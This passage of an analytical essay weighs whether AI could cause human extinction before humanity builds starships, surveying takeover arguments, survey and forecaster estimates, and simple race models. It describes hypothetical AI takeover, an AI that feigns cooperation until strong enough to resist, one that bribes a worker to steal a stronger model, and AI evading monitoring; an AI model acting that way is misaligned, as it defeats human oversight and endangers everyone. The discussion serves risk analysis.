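Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However capable an AI is, it can do only what its access to money, machines and people allows, and they expect organisations to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. They argue that a machine literal-minded enough to turn the planet into paper clips would fail at simple tasks long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Even a badly motivated AI could be harmless if people limited its permissions, monitored what it did and installed automatic cut-offs. People would also have powerful AI tools of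 their own to use against it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, including the claims that AI will spread slowly, that progress has speed limits, and that control is enough without good goals. oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

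Events since 2025 have weakened parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. AI has closed most of the gap with professional forecasters, so half of their prediction already looks doubtful. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that companies sometimes give a system enough freedom to do damage before it has proved reliable. Even Heaven, who thinks extinction is out of the question, says that current models are unreliable and that developers don't monitor them well enough and can't always control them.

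Their point about small jobs works well for an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but less well for one that understands exactly what people want and cooperates only because it is still too weak to resist. Such a system would pass every small test and be given more power each time.

Still, greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee that an AI could take over. A takeover would require many separate safeguards to fail, and each failed attempt would give people a reason to add more. This argument is strongest if AI improves slowly and many competing systems watch one another, and weakest if one system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest or if most of them share the same faults.

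### From takeover to death

If AI systems took over, they might kill people to remove a threat, as a side effect of industry, or for their material and energy. Soares discusses all three reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay about what an AI completely indifferent to humanity would do.

People who had just built one superintelligence might build another. The first might easily defeat unaided humans but have real trouble with a rival. Soares thinks that killing everyone would probably be easier than watching them all forever. In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, agrees that a fairly weak AI might kill a great many people for this reason, and says it might also carry out threats to make people back down. But he thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make humans practically harmless using less than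 a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that it would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person.

Industry would be dangerous because the conditions that suit machines can kill people. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines drew their power from nuclear fusion or from collectors in space, it would all end up as extra heat. After about nine doublings of today's use, that heat would equal roughly a tenth of the absorbed sunlight and warm the surface by about 7 °C. After 12 or 13 doublings, it would match the absorbed sunlight, and the average temperature would approach 70 °C. If power use doubled every year, this would take little more than a decade. These figures come from the balance between the heat Earth receives and the heat it radiates, and leave out changes in clouds,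 ice and water vapour, which could make the warming worse.

People and other living things also contain energy. Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, which is about right for land. Living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, so burning all of them would release very roughly 2 × 10²² joules. That is about 200 years of the world's electricity at today's rate, and it might be useful to an AI industry in its early stages. But the Sun gives off as much energy in about 50 microseconds, so the biosphere would be worth almost nothing as fuel once an AI had collectors around the Sun.

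The collectors would then be the danger, since a complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block the sunlight and freeze the planet. Soares concludes that an indifferent AI would have several reasons to kill everyone, each sufficient on its own. It would have no reason to choose between the Sun's energy and the biosphere's if it could take both.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

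An AI with a solar system at its disposal would need only a tiny share of its resources to spare humanity. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a swarm of solar collectors could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy. Avoiding catastrophic damage to Earth would slow an industrial expansion, but Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In his notes on takeover, Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. The AI could use even less by putting everyone in shelters and letting the oceans boil.

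An AI would therefore have to care about people only slightly. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than this to protect the environment and help strangers, and would also do so to treat fictional characters well or respect gods they doubt exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and doesn't think anyone understands AI psychology well enough to rule them out.

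Yudkowsky accepts that slight concern would be enough but thinks it is as hard to produce as complete concern. He compares this to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11.

The comparison seems wrong because wanting existing people to stay alive is a much simpler goal than wanting everything that humans value, so an AI could acquire the first without the second. Its training on human writing might even make that fairly likely. Soares's better objection is that an AI might care slightly about something only roughly like us. An AI that liked humans might kill them and replace them with an improved version, just as people who set out to preserve nature might decide to change it to prevent wild animals from suffering.

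He also compares humanity's position to that of animals. People haven't killed all the cows, partly because they don't yet have a better way to turn grass into meat. Horses became much rarer after cars were invented, and many of those left are alive because somebody enjoys having them around. A superintelligence could design better workers and trading partners than humans, so humans would have to hope it liked them the way some people like horses.

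People also disagree about what "slight" means. If an AI devotes one-millionth of its resources to people, they are safe, because keeping them alive takes much less than that. But it might instead compare each use of its resources with the alternatives. The fusion probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could reach 762 million galaxies. If sparing people meant giving up a billionth of that, the AI would lose about three-quarters of a galaxy, or perhaps 100 billion stars. An AI that valued humanity a little, but valued those stars more, would let everyone die. Greenblatt replies that even among people who try to do the most good, most would not kill a planet's inhabitants to gain another galaxy. Critics answer that an AI need not share this human reluctance.

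Self-interest could also protect people. An AI might preserve them, or at least records of their brains, to sell to aliens who cared about them. Christiano also mentions that civilisations that kept control of their AI could run simulations in which an AI falsely believed it had defeated its makers, and reward it for sparing them. An AI that really had defeated its makers would then have some reason to spare them, in case it was in a simulation too. Soares finds the sale to aliens plausible but doubts it would reassure people who ask whether AI will kill them, since it probably involves something most of them would call death. He isn't persuaded by the more elaborate theories of cooperation.

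Greenblatt puts rough numbers on all this. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, through concern or trade, and about 20% likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough. There is also perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. After combining these, he arrives at the following chances of extinction if misaligned AIs take over:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
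|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Killing people to win or keep power, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5% |
| AI that actively wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% |

Together these make up his estimate of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings his overall figure to about half of humanity. Christiano similarly thinks there is about an even chance that a takeover would kill billions. He thinks war between AI systems is a more likely cause than total indifference, because an AI at war might need every available resource within days, even if waiting would do almost no harm to AI civilisation as a whole.

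All these figures are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is good enough to show that death doesn't follow automatically from takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the point a distraction. "So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares relying on that chance to drinking poison because a miracle cure might leave you merely paralysed. That is a reasonable argument against building the AI, but it doesn't raise the probability that everyone would die, which is what the second claim requires.

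### People who use AI to kill

AI could also cause extinction while doing what somebody told it to do. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort possible omnicides, which they define as the deaths of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Their five categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, a small group of individuals or an AI. Every case fits at least one category, and they put a case that fits several under the first one it fits.

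In the unintentional scenario, each decision is a normal commercial or political one. Robots gain legal rights, soon do nearly all the work, and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that doesn't harm machines goes unchecked. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve.

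In the state scenario, countries have automated their industries and no longer need to trade with one another. They put millions of drones on their borders and program them to respond to any violation. Each response crosses another country's line and triggers a larger response. Leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak, and the drones keep fighting even as the people they are defending die.

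In the institutional scenario, robotics companies become self-sufficient and end up at war with their own governments. One company secretly develops a disease, along with a vaccine for its staff, hoping to use them to bargain for safety. It releases the disease, the bargaining fails, and most of humanity dies. In the scenario about individuals, terrorists who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in a realistic simulated world until the plan has no flaws.

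In the last scenario, a social media AI has learned to want to survive by imitating people. It bribes and frightens a worker into handing over a copy of a more powerful AI, and the two AIs and their human allies win a world war. The AIs give the survivors pleasant lives until robots can run the economy alone, then use the survivors and the rest of the biosphere as raw material.

Critch and Tsimerman tell these stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and don't estimate how likely each story is. The taxonomy is useful because solving the problem of AI goals would prevent only some of the disasters. The terrorists, for example, would want a perfectly obedient AI. Huckins gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and asks what it would have done with a tool that could design a disease deadlier than Ebola and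 more contagious than measles. Defenders would have to prepare for every possible biological weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The stories are less convincing as accounts of strict extinction, because "almost all" can still leave many people alive. In the institutional scenario, the company vaccinates its own employees, who could go on to have children.

### How hard it would be to kill the last survivors

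RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, studied the risk of human extinction from AI in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). The Sociable describes the study's three scenarios, in which AI helps to cause a nuclear war, releases deadly diseases or deliberately disrupts the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

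Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so killing all of them would be much harder than killing nearly all of them. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, thousands of times as many as the 300 who might be able to restore the population. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and considered disease a greater threat. Even after a pandemic, something would have to find the people who had isolated themselves, and RAND thought robots would need much more development before they could do that.

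According to RAND, to kill everyone an AI would have to have human extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade or deceive people into helping without revealing the plan, and keep itself running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer thinks this would be extremely difficult, though he doesn't call it impossible. He recommends stronger safety measures rather than an end to AI research.

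This is a strong argument against extinction by a single catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered disease. It is much weaker if AI systems have already taken over, because they would not need to hurry. People have carried out genocides with simple weapons once they controlled their victims. An AI that found and killed nine-tenths of the remaining survivors every decade would reduce 800,000 people to about one in 60 years.

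RAND's first requirement, that an AI have extinction as an objective, also leaves out the routes that worry Soares and Christiano most. An AI could kill everyone without that objective if its industry made Earth too hot to live on, even on remote islands. But an AI that neither wanted everyone dead nor damaged the whole planet would have little reason to search for the last few thousand people, who could hardly threaten it.

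Killing everyone would be harder for human attackers than for an AI that had already taken over. Terrorists who released a disease would probably have neither robots to hunt down the survivors nor decades to do it, and some survivors would be trying to find the terrorists.

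## How likely AI is to come first

The second claim is that AI will kill everyone before humanity gains launch capability. How likely this is depends on how dangerous AI is in each period and how long starships will take. Many people have published estimates of the danger, but most cover outcomes broader than extinction, and several have no date.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

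AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts got replies from only about one in ten of the people it contacted. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

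Forecasters have given lower figures. In 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting events) assessed threats to humanity in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The superforecasters' figure was roughly a tenth of that.

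The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel every few weeks. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. Such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion people alive, so the same experts should consider extinction even less likely.

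### Estimates from people who work on AI

People in the field gave much higher figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The table lists estimates that other researchers gave that month or that commentators cited in the debate that followed. They come from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

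| Who | Outcome | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Extinction | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
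| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |

Christiano sounded more alarmed two months later, when he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In the transcript, published as Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that people would then be as powerless to stop the AI systems as one person facing the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the real risk to be lower, because they won't take the fastest path, but still "exceptionally high".

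Christiano is forecasting takeover, not extinction. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but doesn't say that everyone would. If a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Christiano's September figure of a 15% chance of takeover in three years implies about a 4% chance of extinction, and his even chance of takeover on the fastest path implies about 12%.

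He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies a lifetime risk of at least a fifth. This too is an individual's risk of dying, which is different from the risk that nobody survives.

Axios described a similar mood in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). Many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Their fears are evidence about models that few outsiders have seen, but they can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

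### Why the figures differ so much

Some of the disagreement arises because people are estimating different things, such as a 15% chance of losing control in three years and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Lists of famous people's estimates often obscure this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46% among estimates of extinction risk, though it warns that people define "doom" differently. He gave that figure in 2023 for the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

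Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer near 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already. People who choose a career in AI safety probably are too, though they also know more about the subject.

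AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that worried researchers distort its survey. Its invitations don't mention risk, and in 2023 researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But many of the answers behind that 5% came from people who had barely considered the question, so the survey shows that concern is common among AI researchers but is much weaker evidence of the size of the danger.

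The researchers' other answers are another reason for caution. In the latest survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098. The questions are so similar that the 56-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts also calls the survey's forecasts rough estimates.

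The superforecasters' low figures also deserve less trust than their general record suggests. In the 2022 tournament, both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances that then happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. Forecasts made in 2026 already look too low as well. In April and May, the panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person about 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Still, a person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and be right that it won't kill everyone.

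Kauk put the AI Impacts survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than researchers' did. But the models were trained on text that includes the surveys, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

Christiano and Hinton both admit that nobody knows how to calculate the risk. We can't count how often AI killed everyone on similar planets, and we will learn only slowly from experience who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance in ten years and another gives it 1%. Someone who trusts them equally at the start and survives the ten years should still give the first forecaster a 48% chance of being right, and the second 52%.

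Many people who know the technology don't consider the risk of extinction negligible, but most of them put it well below 50%. It would therefore be unreasonable to treat the risk as negligible or extinction as certain. We can't tell from these numbers whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 20%.

### Hanson against Shapira

Robin Hanson expects civilisations like ours to fill galaxies if they survive, and has spent decades thinking about what might stop them. In 2024 he debated AI with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50%, and Hanson put it below 1%.

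Hanson and Shapira disagreed first about which trend to follow. Hanson looks at economic growth and how quickly machines take over human jobs, so he thinks human-level AI could be a century away. He does expect growth to jump at some point, with the world economy doubling every two months or so instead of every 15 years. Shapira looks at how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well, and argues that a machine could become dangerous long before it affected employment figures. He compares humanity to tigers during the Industrial Revolution, which could not have adapted in time even if they had noticed the factories.

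Events since 2024 support Shapira's view on speed. Christiano said in his second lecture that, in one test made of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, AI systems did under 2% acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. That makes a wait of a century look much less likely, though it isn't direct evidence about extinction.

The deeper disagreement is about whether one system could become far more capable than everyone else. Hanson thinks progress comes from many people accumulating innovations and copying them from one another, so it is hard for any small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole. Many competing AIs would then advance together during rapid growth, and people could keep a place among them under shared laws, much as they live alongside powerful corporations. Shapira thinks intelligence is a single power that one machine could have in vastly greater amounts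 than all of humanity, and that ideas could spread instantly inside such a machine without a wider society. Shapira also thinks shared laws protect the weak only as long as the strong want them to.

OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, which fits Hanson's picture of competition better than it fits the idea of a single runaway system. But competition helps people only if some of the competitors are on their side, and several AI companies could make systems with the same fault.

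According to Shapira, Hanson arrives at a probability below 1% by multiplying about seven assumptions, including that one system improves enormously, that its goals diverge from ours, and that nobody notices and shuts it down in time. If each has a 50% chance, the product is 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. Shapira replies that the assumptions aren't independent, because a system that had already improved enormously would probably be able to evade monitoring. If each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are true, the product is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Two people who accept the same steps can therefore reach almost exactly Hanson's and Shapira's estimates by assigning the steps different probabilities.

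Hanson and Shapira may also mean different things by doom. Hanson has argued elsewhere that AIs would be humanity's descendants, and that much of the fear of them is the familiar fear of descendants with strange values. He might count it as a success if machines gradually and peacefully inherited the galaxy. The settlers he imagines need not be human, which helps explain how he can be confident that the galaxy will be transformed and relaxed about AI. If people died out in that future, it would still be human extinction, even if Hanson approved of their successors. Shapira considers humanity doomed once a more powerful AI stops obeying people and doesn't share their values.

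In a second debate in June 2026, Shapira (2026) divided his case into three claims: godlike AI is coming soon, its makers won't give the first such systems the right goals, and even well-behaved superintelligence would lead to a lethal world. By "soon" he means roughly the next ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. The third claim implies that the danger would continue even if the first superintelligence turned out well, so AI could still kill humanity before people transformed the galaxy.

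### When superintelligence and starships might arrive

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, but its lead author's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 by the time it came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for the full automation of programming three to five years later. During 2026, the group's forecasts moved earlier again. Its November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

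The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a slower pace. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning an AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of the 80%. Superintelligence is a higher standard, so it should take longer, though perhaps not much longer if AI does the research.

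There are far fewer forecasts of when humanity could launch a starship. Ivliev guesses that an industry in space will be able to run and extend itself in 50 to 200 years, between 2076 and 2226, and a starship would presumably come some time after that. Olson expects a launch late this century. Both are single authors' guesses and have much less support than the AI forecasts.

Companies do have nearer-term plans for space. Google announced in 2025 that it would launch two satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027 to test whether data centres could run on sunlight in orbit. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. In early February its founder, Elon Musk, said the company was turning to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it might build in under ten years.

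Orbital computing would bring cheaper launches and a large industry with a reason to build in space. But the chips would still come from Earth, and the satellites couldn't make more satellites. A lunar city that could grow from lunar material would be much closer to what a starship needs. Ellery's group is working on that kind of growth and is still trying to print a good electric motor.

On present forecasts, very capable AI should arrive well before starships. The panel's middle range for AI ends in 2065, 11 years before Ivliev's range for starships begins.

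### The race with constant rates

Suppose that in each year humanity has a chance m of gaining launch capability and a chance h of dying out because of AI, and that neither changes. If both chances are small and nothing else ends the race, the probability that launch capability comes first is

m / (m + h)

The probability that launch comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The middle of Ivliev's range is 125 years, so the launch rate m is 1/125, or 0.8% a year. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the probability is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. If the hazard is 1% a year, it is 0.8/1.8, or 44%.

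A constant rate of 0.8% allows a small chance of a starship next year, which is much too generous. The table's last column instead assumes that launch capability takes exactly 125 years, which humanity survives with probability e^(−125h). Two rows use the expert panel's forecasts of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so they overstate the extinction risk those experts see.

| AI hazard per year | Roughly equivalent to | Launch first, constant rates | Launch first, fixed wait |
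|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Expert panel, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 each year | 89% | 88% |
| 0.14% | Expert panel, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | 85% | 84% |
| 1% | Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 44% | 29% |

The last row would make the second claim more likely true than false, but it requires Hubinger's risk to continue at the same rate for over a century, which his estimate doesn't imply. It covers the next ten years, when he and many others expect companies to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it.

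### A single dangerous transition

If most of the danger comes when superintelligence first appears, it makes more sense to treat AI as one hurdle. Let p be the chance that the transition kills everyone. If it comes before launch capability and the danger then ends, humanity's chance of surviving AI is simply

1 − p

The waiting time no longer matters, because a total risk of 10% leaves a 90% chance of survival whether starships take 50 years or 500. On this view, Hubinger's estimate makes the second claim probably false. Extending it at a constant rate for 125 years would make the claim probably true.

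The transition might be a series of events. If companies kept building new kinds of superintelligence, and each brought an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n of them would be (1 − p)^n. With a 10% risk from each, the chance of surviving ten would be about 35%. Shapira's claim that even well-behaved superintelligence leads to a lethal world is a more extreme version of this worry. But the first safe superintelligence might help people make later ones safe, or prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

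Whether the danger from AI passes therefore matters as much as its size. Takeover by an AI with the wrong goals is better treated as a one-time risk, because a successful takeover would settle the outcome, and an AI reliably on humanity's side could help defend it. Misuse fits a constant rate of risk better, since somebody might try to build an AI-designed disease in any year.

### AI speeds up both sides

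The race formula also treats the two rates as separate, although the same technology affects both. An AI that can design factories, run robots and invent better engines would speed up the development of starships, but it would also have much of what it needed to overpower people.

The odds depend on which rate AI raises by the larger factor. If AI made both rates ten times higher, the odds would not change. A launch rate of 8% a year against a hazard of 10% still gives a 44% chance that launch comes first, though one or the other would happen sooner. In the 89% case, the launch rate is 0.8% and the hazard is 0.1%. If AI raises the hazard tenfold but only doubles the launch rate, the chance that launch comes first falls to 62%. If it raises the launch rate tenfold and only doubles the hazard, the chance rises to 98%.

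AI will probably become dangerous before humanity can build starships. Breaking into computers, manipulating people and designing a disease all take less physical work than building a machine that can mine another star's asteroids, and starship engineers will have to wait for tests that last years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano warns of material risk within the next 6 to 18 months, and nobody expects a starship by then.

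The gap narrows because an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have a reason to wait until machines could keep its power stations and factories running. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI might move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them, and humanity begins to settle space at around the same time. Those first settlements are within the solar system, but an economy that can run without people has most of what it needs to build starships. So the most dangerous moment might come shortly before humanity can launch them.

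Humanity would gain little by launching its first interstellar ship just before a hostile AI took over. The AI could send something faster after the ship, and the ship itself would probably depend on a similar AI.

### A world that holds back

Governments could try to break the link by banning superintelligence and letting humanity reach the stars slowly. The AI hazard would fall, but not to zero, because someone might violate the ban. If it fell to 0.05% a year and launch capability took 500 years on average, a rate of 0.2% a year, the probability of launch coming before AI extinction would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%.

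A longer wait also gives other dangers more time. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 7% per century, or 0.07% a year, from everything except AI. Including this risk lowers the chance of reaching launch capability to about 62%. On these made-up but reasonable numbers, a permanent ban would be better for survival than a single dangerous transition only if the transition had more than about a 38% chance of killing everyone. Many survey respondents put the risk lower than that, while Irving and Williams put it higher.

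A permanent ban might also hinder the starship. People on Earth can operate robots on the Moon with a delay of under three seconds, but messages to a factory at Proxima Centauri would take years. The factory would need either a crew, which probably means a voyage of centuries, or an AI able to handle years of unexpected problems alone. A government might permit an AI that was good at mining and repairs and little else, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

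A temporary delay avoids most of these drawbacks. The AI Futures Project recommends one in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At the rates above, the risk of extinction from all causes over those ten years would be about 1.2%. If superintelligence in 2030 had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the delay would improve humanity's chances if it reduced that risk to below 19%.

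## What AI would do with the galaxy if humanity died

If AI killed everyone before the first starship left, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead, as Karnofsky notes, so the galaxy might still be transformed. For that reason, Hanson says in a recent interview (Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*) that an AI that killed all humans and then remade the galaxy couldn't be the Great Filter.

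### Why a surviving AI might expand

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so being intelligent wouldn't make an AI content to stay in its home star system. Instrumental convergence applies to stars as much as to money or computers, because an AI could use another star's energy whether it wanted to prove theorems, build statues or run simulations.

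*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Let A be the set of plans an AI can carry out now, and B the set it could carry out with more resources. If B contains everything in A, at no extra cost, then

value of the best plan in B ≥ value of the best plan in A

This doesn't establish that an AI would seek more resources. The extra resources are useless if the two sides are equal, and getting them takes time and resources and may provoke a response. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also gives only qualified support to the claim that AI would seek resources.

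These reservations matter less when the resource is a star and nobody on Earth is left to respond. In six billionths of a second, a Sun-like star emits energy equal to the kinetic energy of a 500-tonne probe moving at 1% of light speed.

An impatient AI might still not bother. Suppose it values energy less the later it arrives, at a discount rate of r per year. If a probe takes T years to reach a star that gives off P joules a year, and launching it takes E joules, the launch is worthwhile when

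(P / r) × e^(−rT) > E

For a Sun-like star 440 years away, P is about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules. The star is worth 30 million times the launch energy at a discount rate of 5%, but less than a hundredth of the launch energy at 10%. The break-even rate is about 9%. The formula ignores failed probes and the time needed to build collectors. It also assumes that energy at another star is as useful as energy at home, which would be false for an AI whose goals concerned only Earth.

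An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would have a reason to leave early, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) takes the farthest distance that light leaving today could ever cover as the limit on travel, and any delay reduces it. According to *A Map of the Universe*, signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, roughly 3% of those in the observable universe. Slow craft would reach far fewer. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that a craft would have to start at more than 1% of light speed to get beyond the Virgo cluster, a large, fairly close group of galaxies.

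An AI would not need to rush to use the Milky Way's stars, because gravity keeps them together as the universe expands. But an AI in a hurry to reach other galaxies could use the energy and material of nearby stars to launch probes, so it would probably transform much of our galaxy in the process.

### Stars with nobody to enjoy them

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that ten thousand years from now, machinery surrounds every star within ten thousand light-years and harvests its energy without making anyone happy.

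That would require probes travelling at almost the speed of light, which might not survive the dust between the stars. At 1% of light speed, the machines would have spread only 100 light-years by then. The slower speed would make little difference over a billion years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little consciousness in this future because they doubt that efficient thinking requires it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. They add that many AI enthusiasts once insisted that copying a human brain neuron by neuron was the only realistic way to build AI, but developers found a faster way. An AI that started out conscious might remove its own consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals. They conclude that joy will last only if something powerful aims to preserve it.

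They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. Even if an AI did fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, they would consider that a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another.

Complexity wouldn't be enough either. In a parable by Soares, an AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, no two alike, to satisfy drives it picked up in training. Nobody watches, because an audience would use resources that could go into more shows.

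Yudkowsky and Soares say that their view of consciousness is a guess. Deep Blue shows that a machine can do one narrow task well without feeling anything, but it is weak evidence about a system that has to understand itself and other minds. No theory of consciousness is well enough established to settle whether such a system would be conscious. If certain kinds of thinking are always conscious, a galaxy full of superintelligences might contain an enormous amount of unintended and possibly unpleasant experience.

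### What could keep the machines at home

AI might stop when people were no longer there to use it, as Dougan expects. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, warns that our intuitions about intelligence come from evolved minds, and AI has a different origin. But an AI without desires or consciousness could still follow an old instruction indefinitely, such as one to keep expanding a mining operation. Expansion would end with humanity only if nobody had left a capable system running with an open-ended task.

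The same would be true if people wiped themselves out with an obedient AI, for example by using it to design a disease. If they did this before machines could run the economy, the power stations would soon fail and the AI would stop running. If they did it later, the outcome would depend on the instructions they had left the AI.

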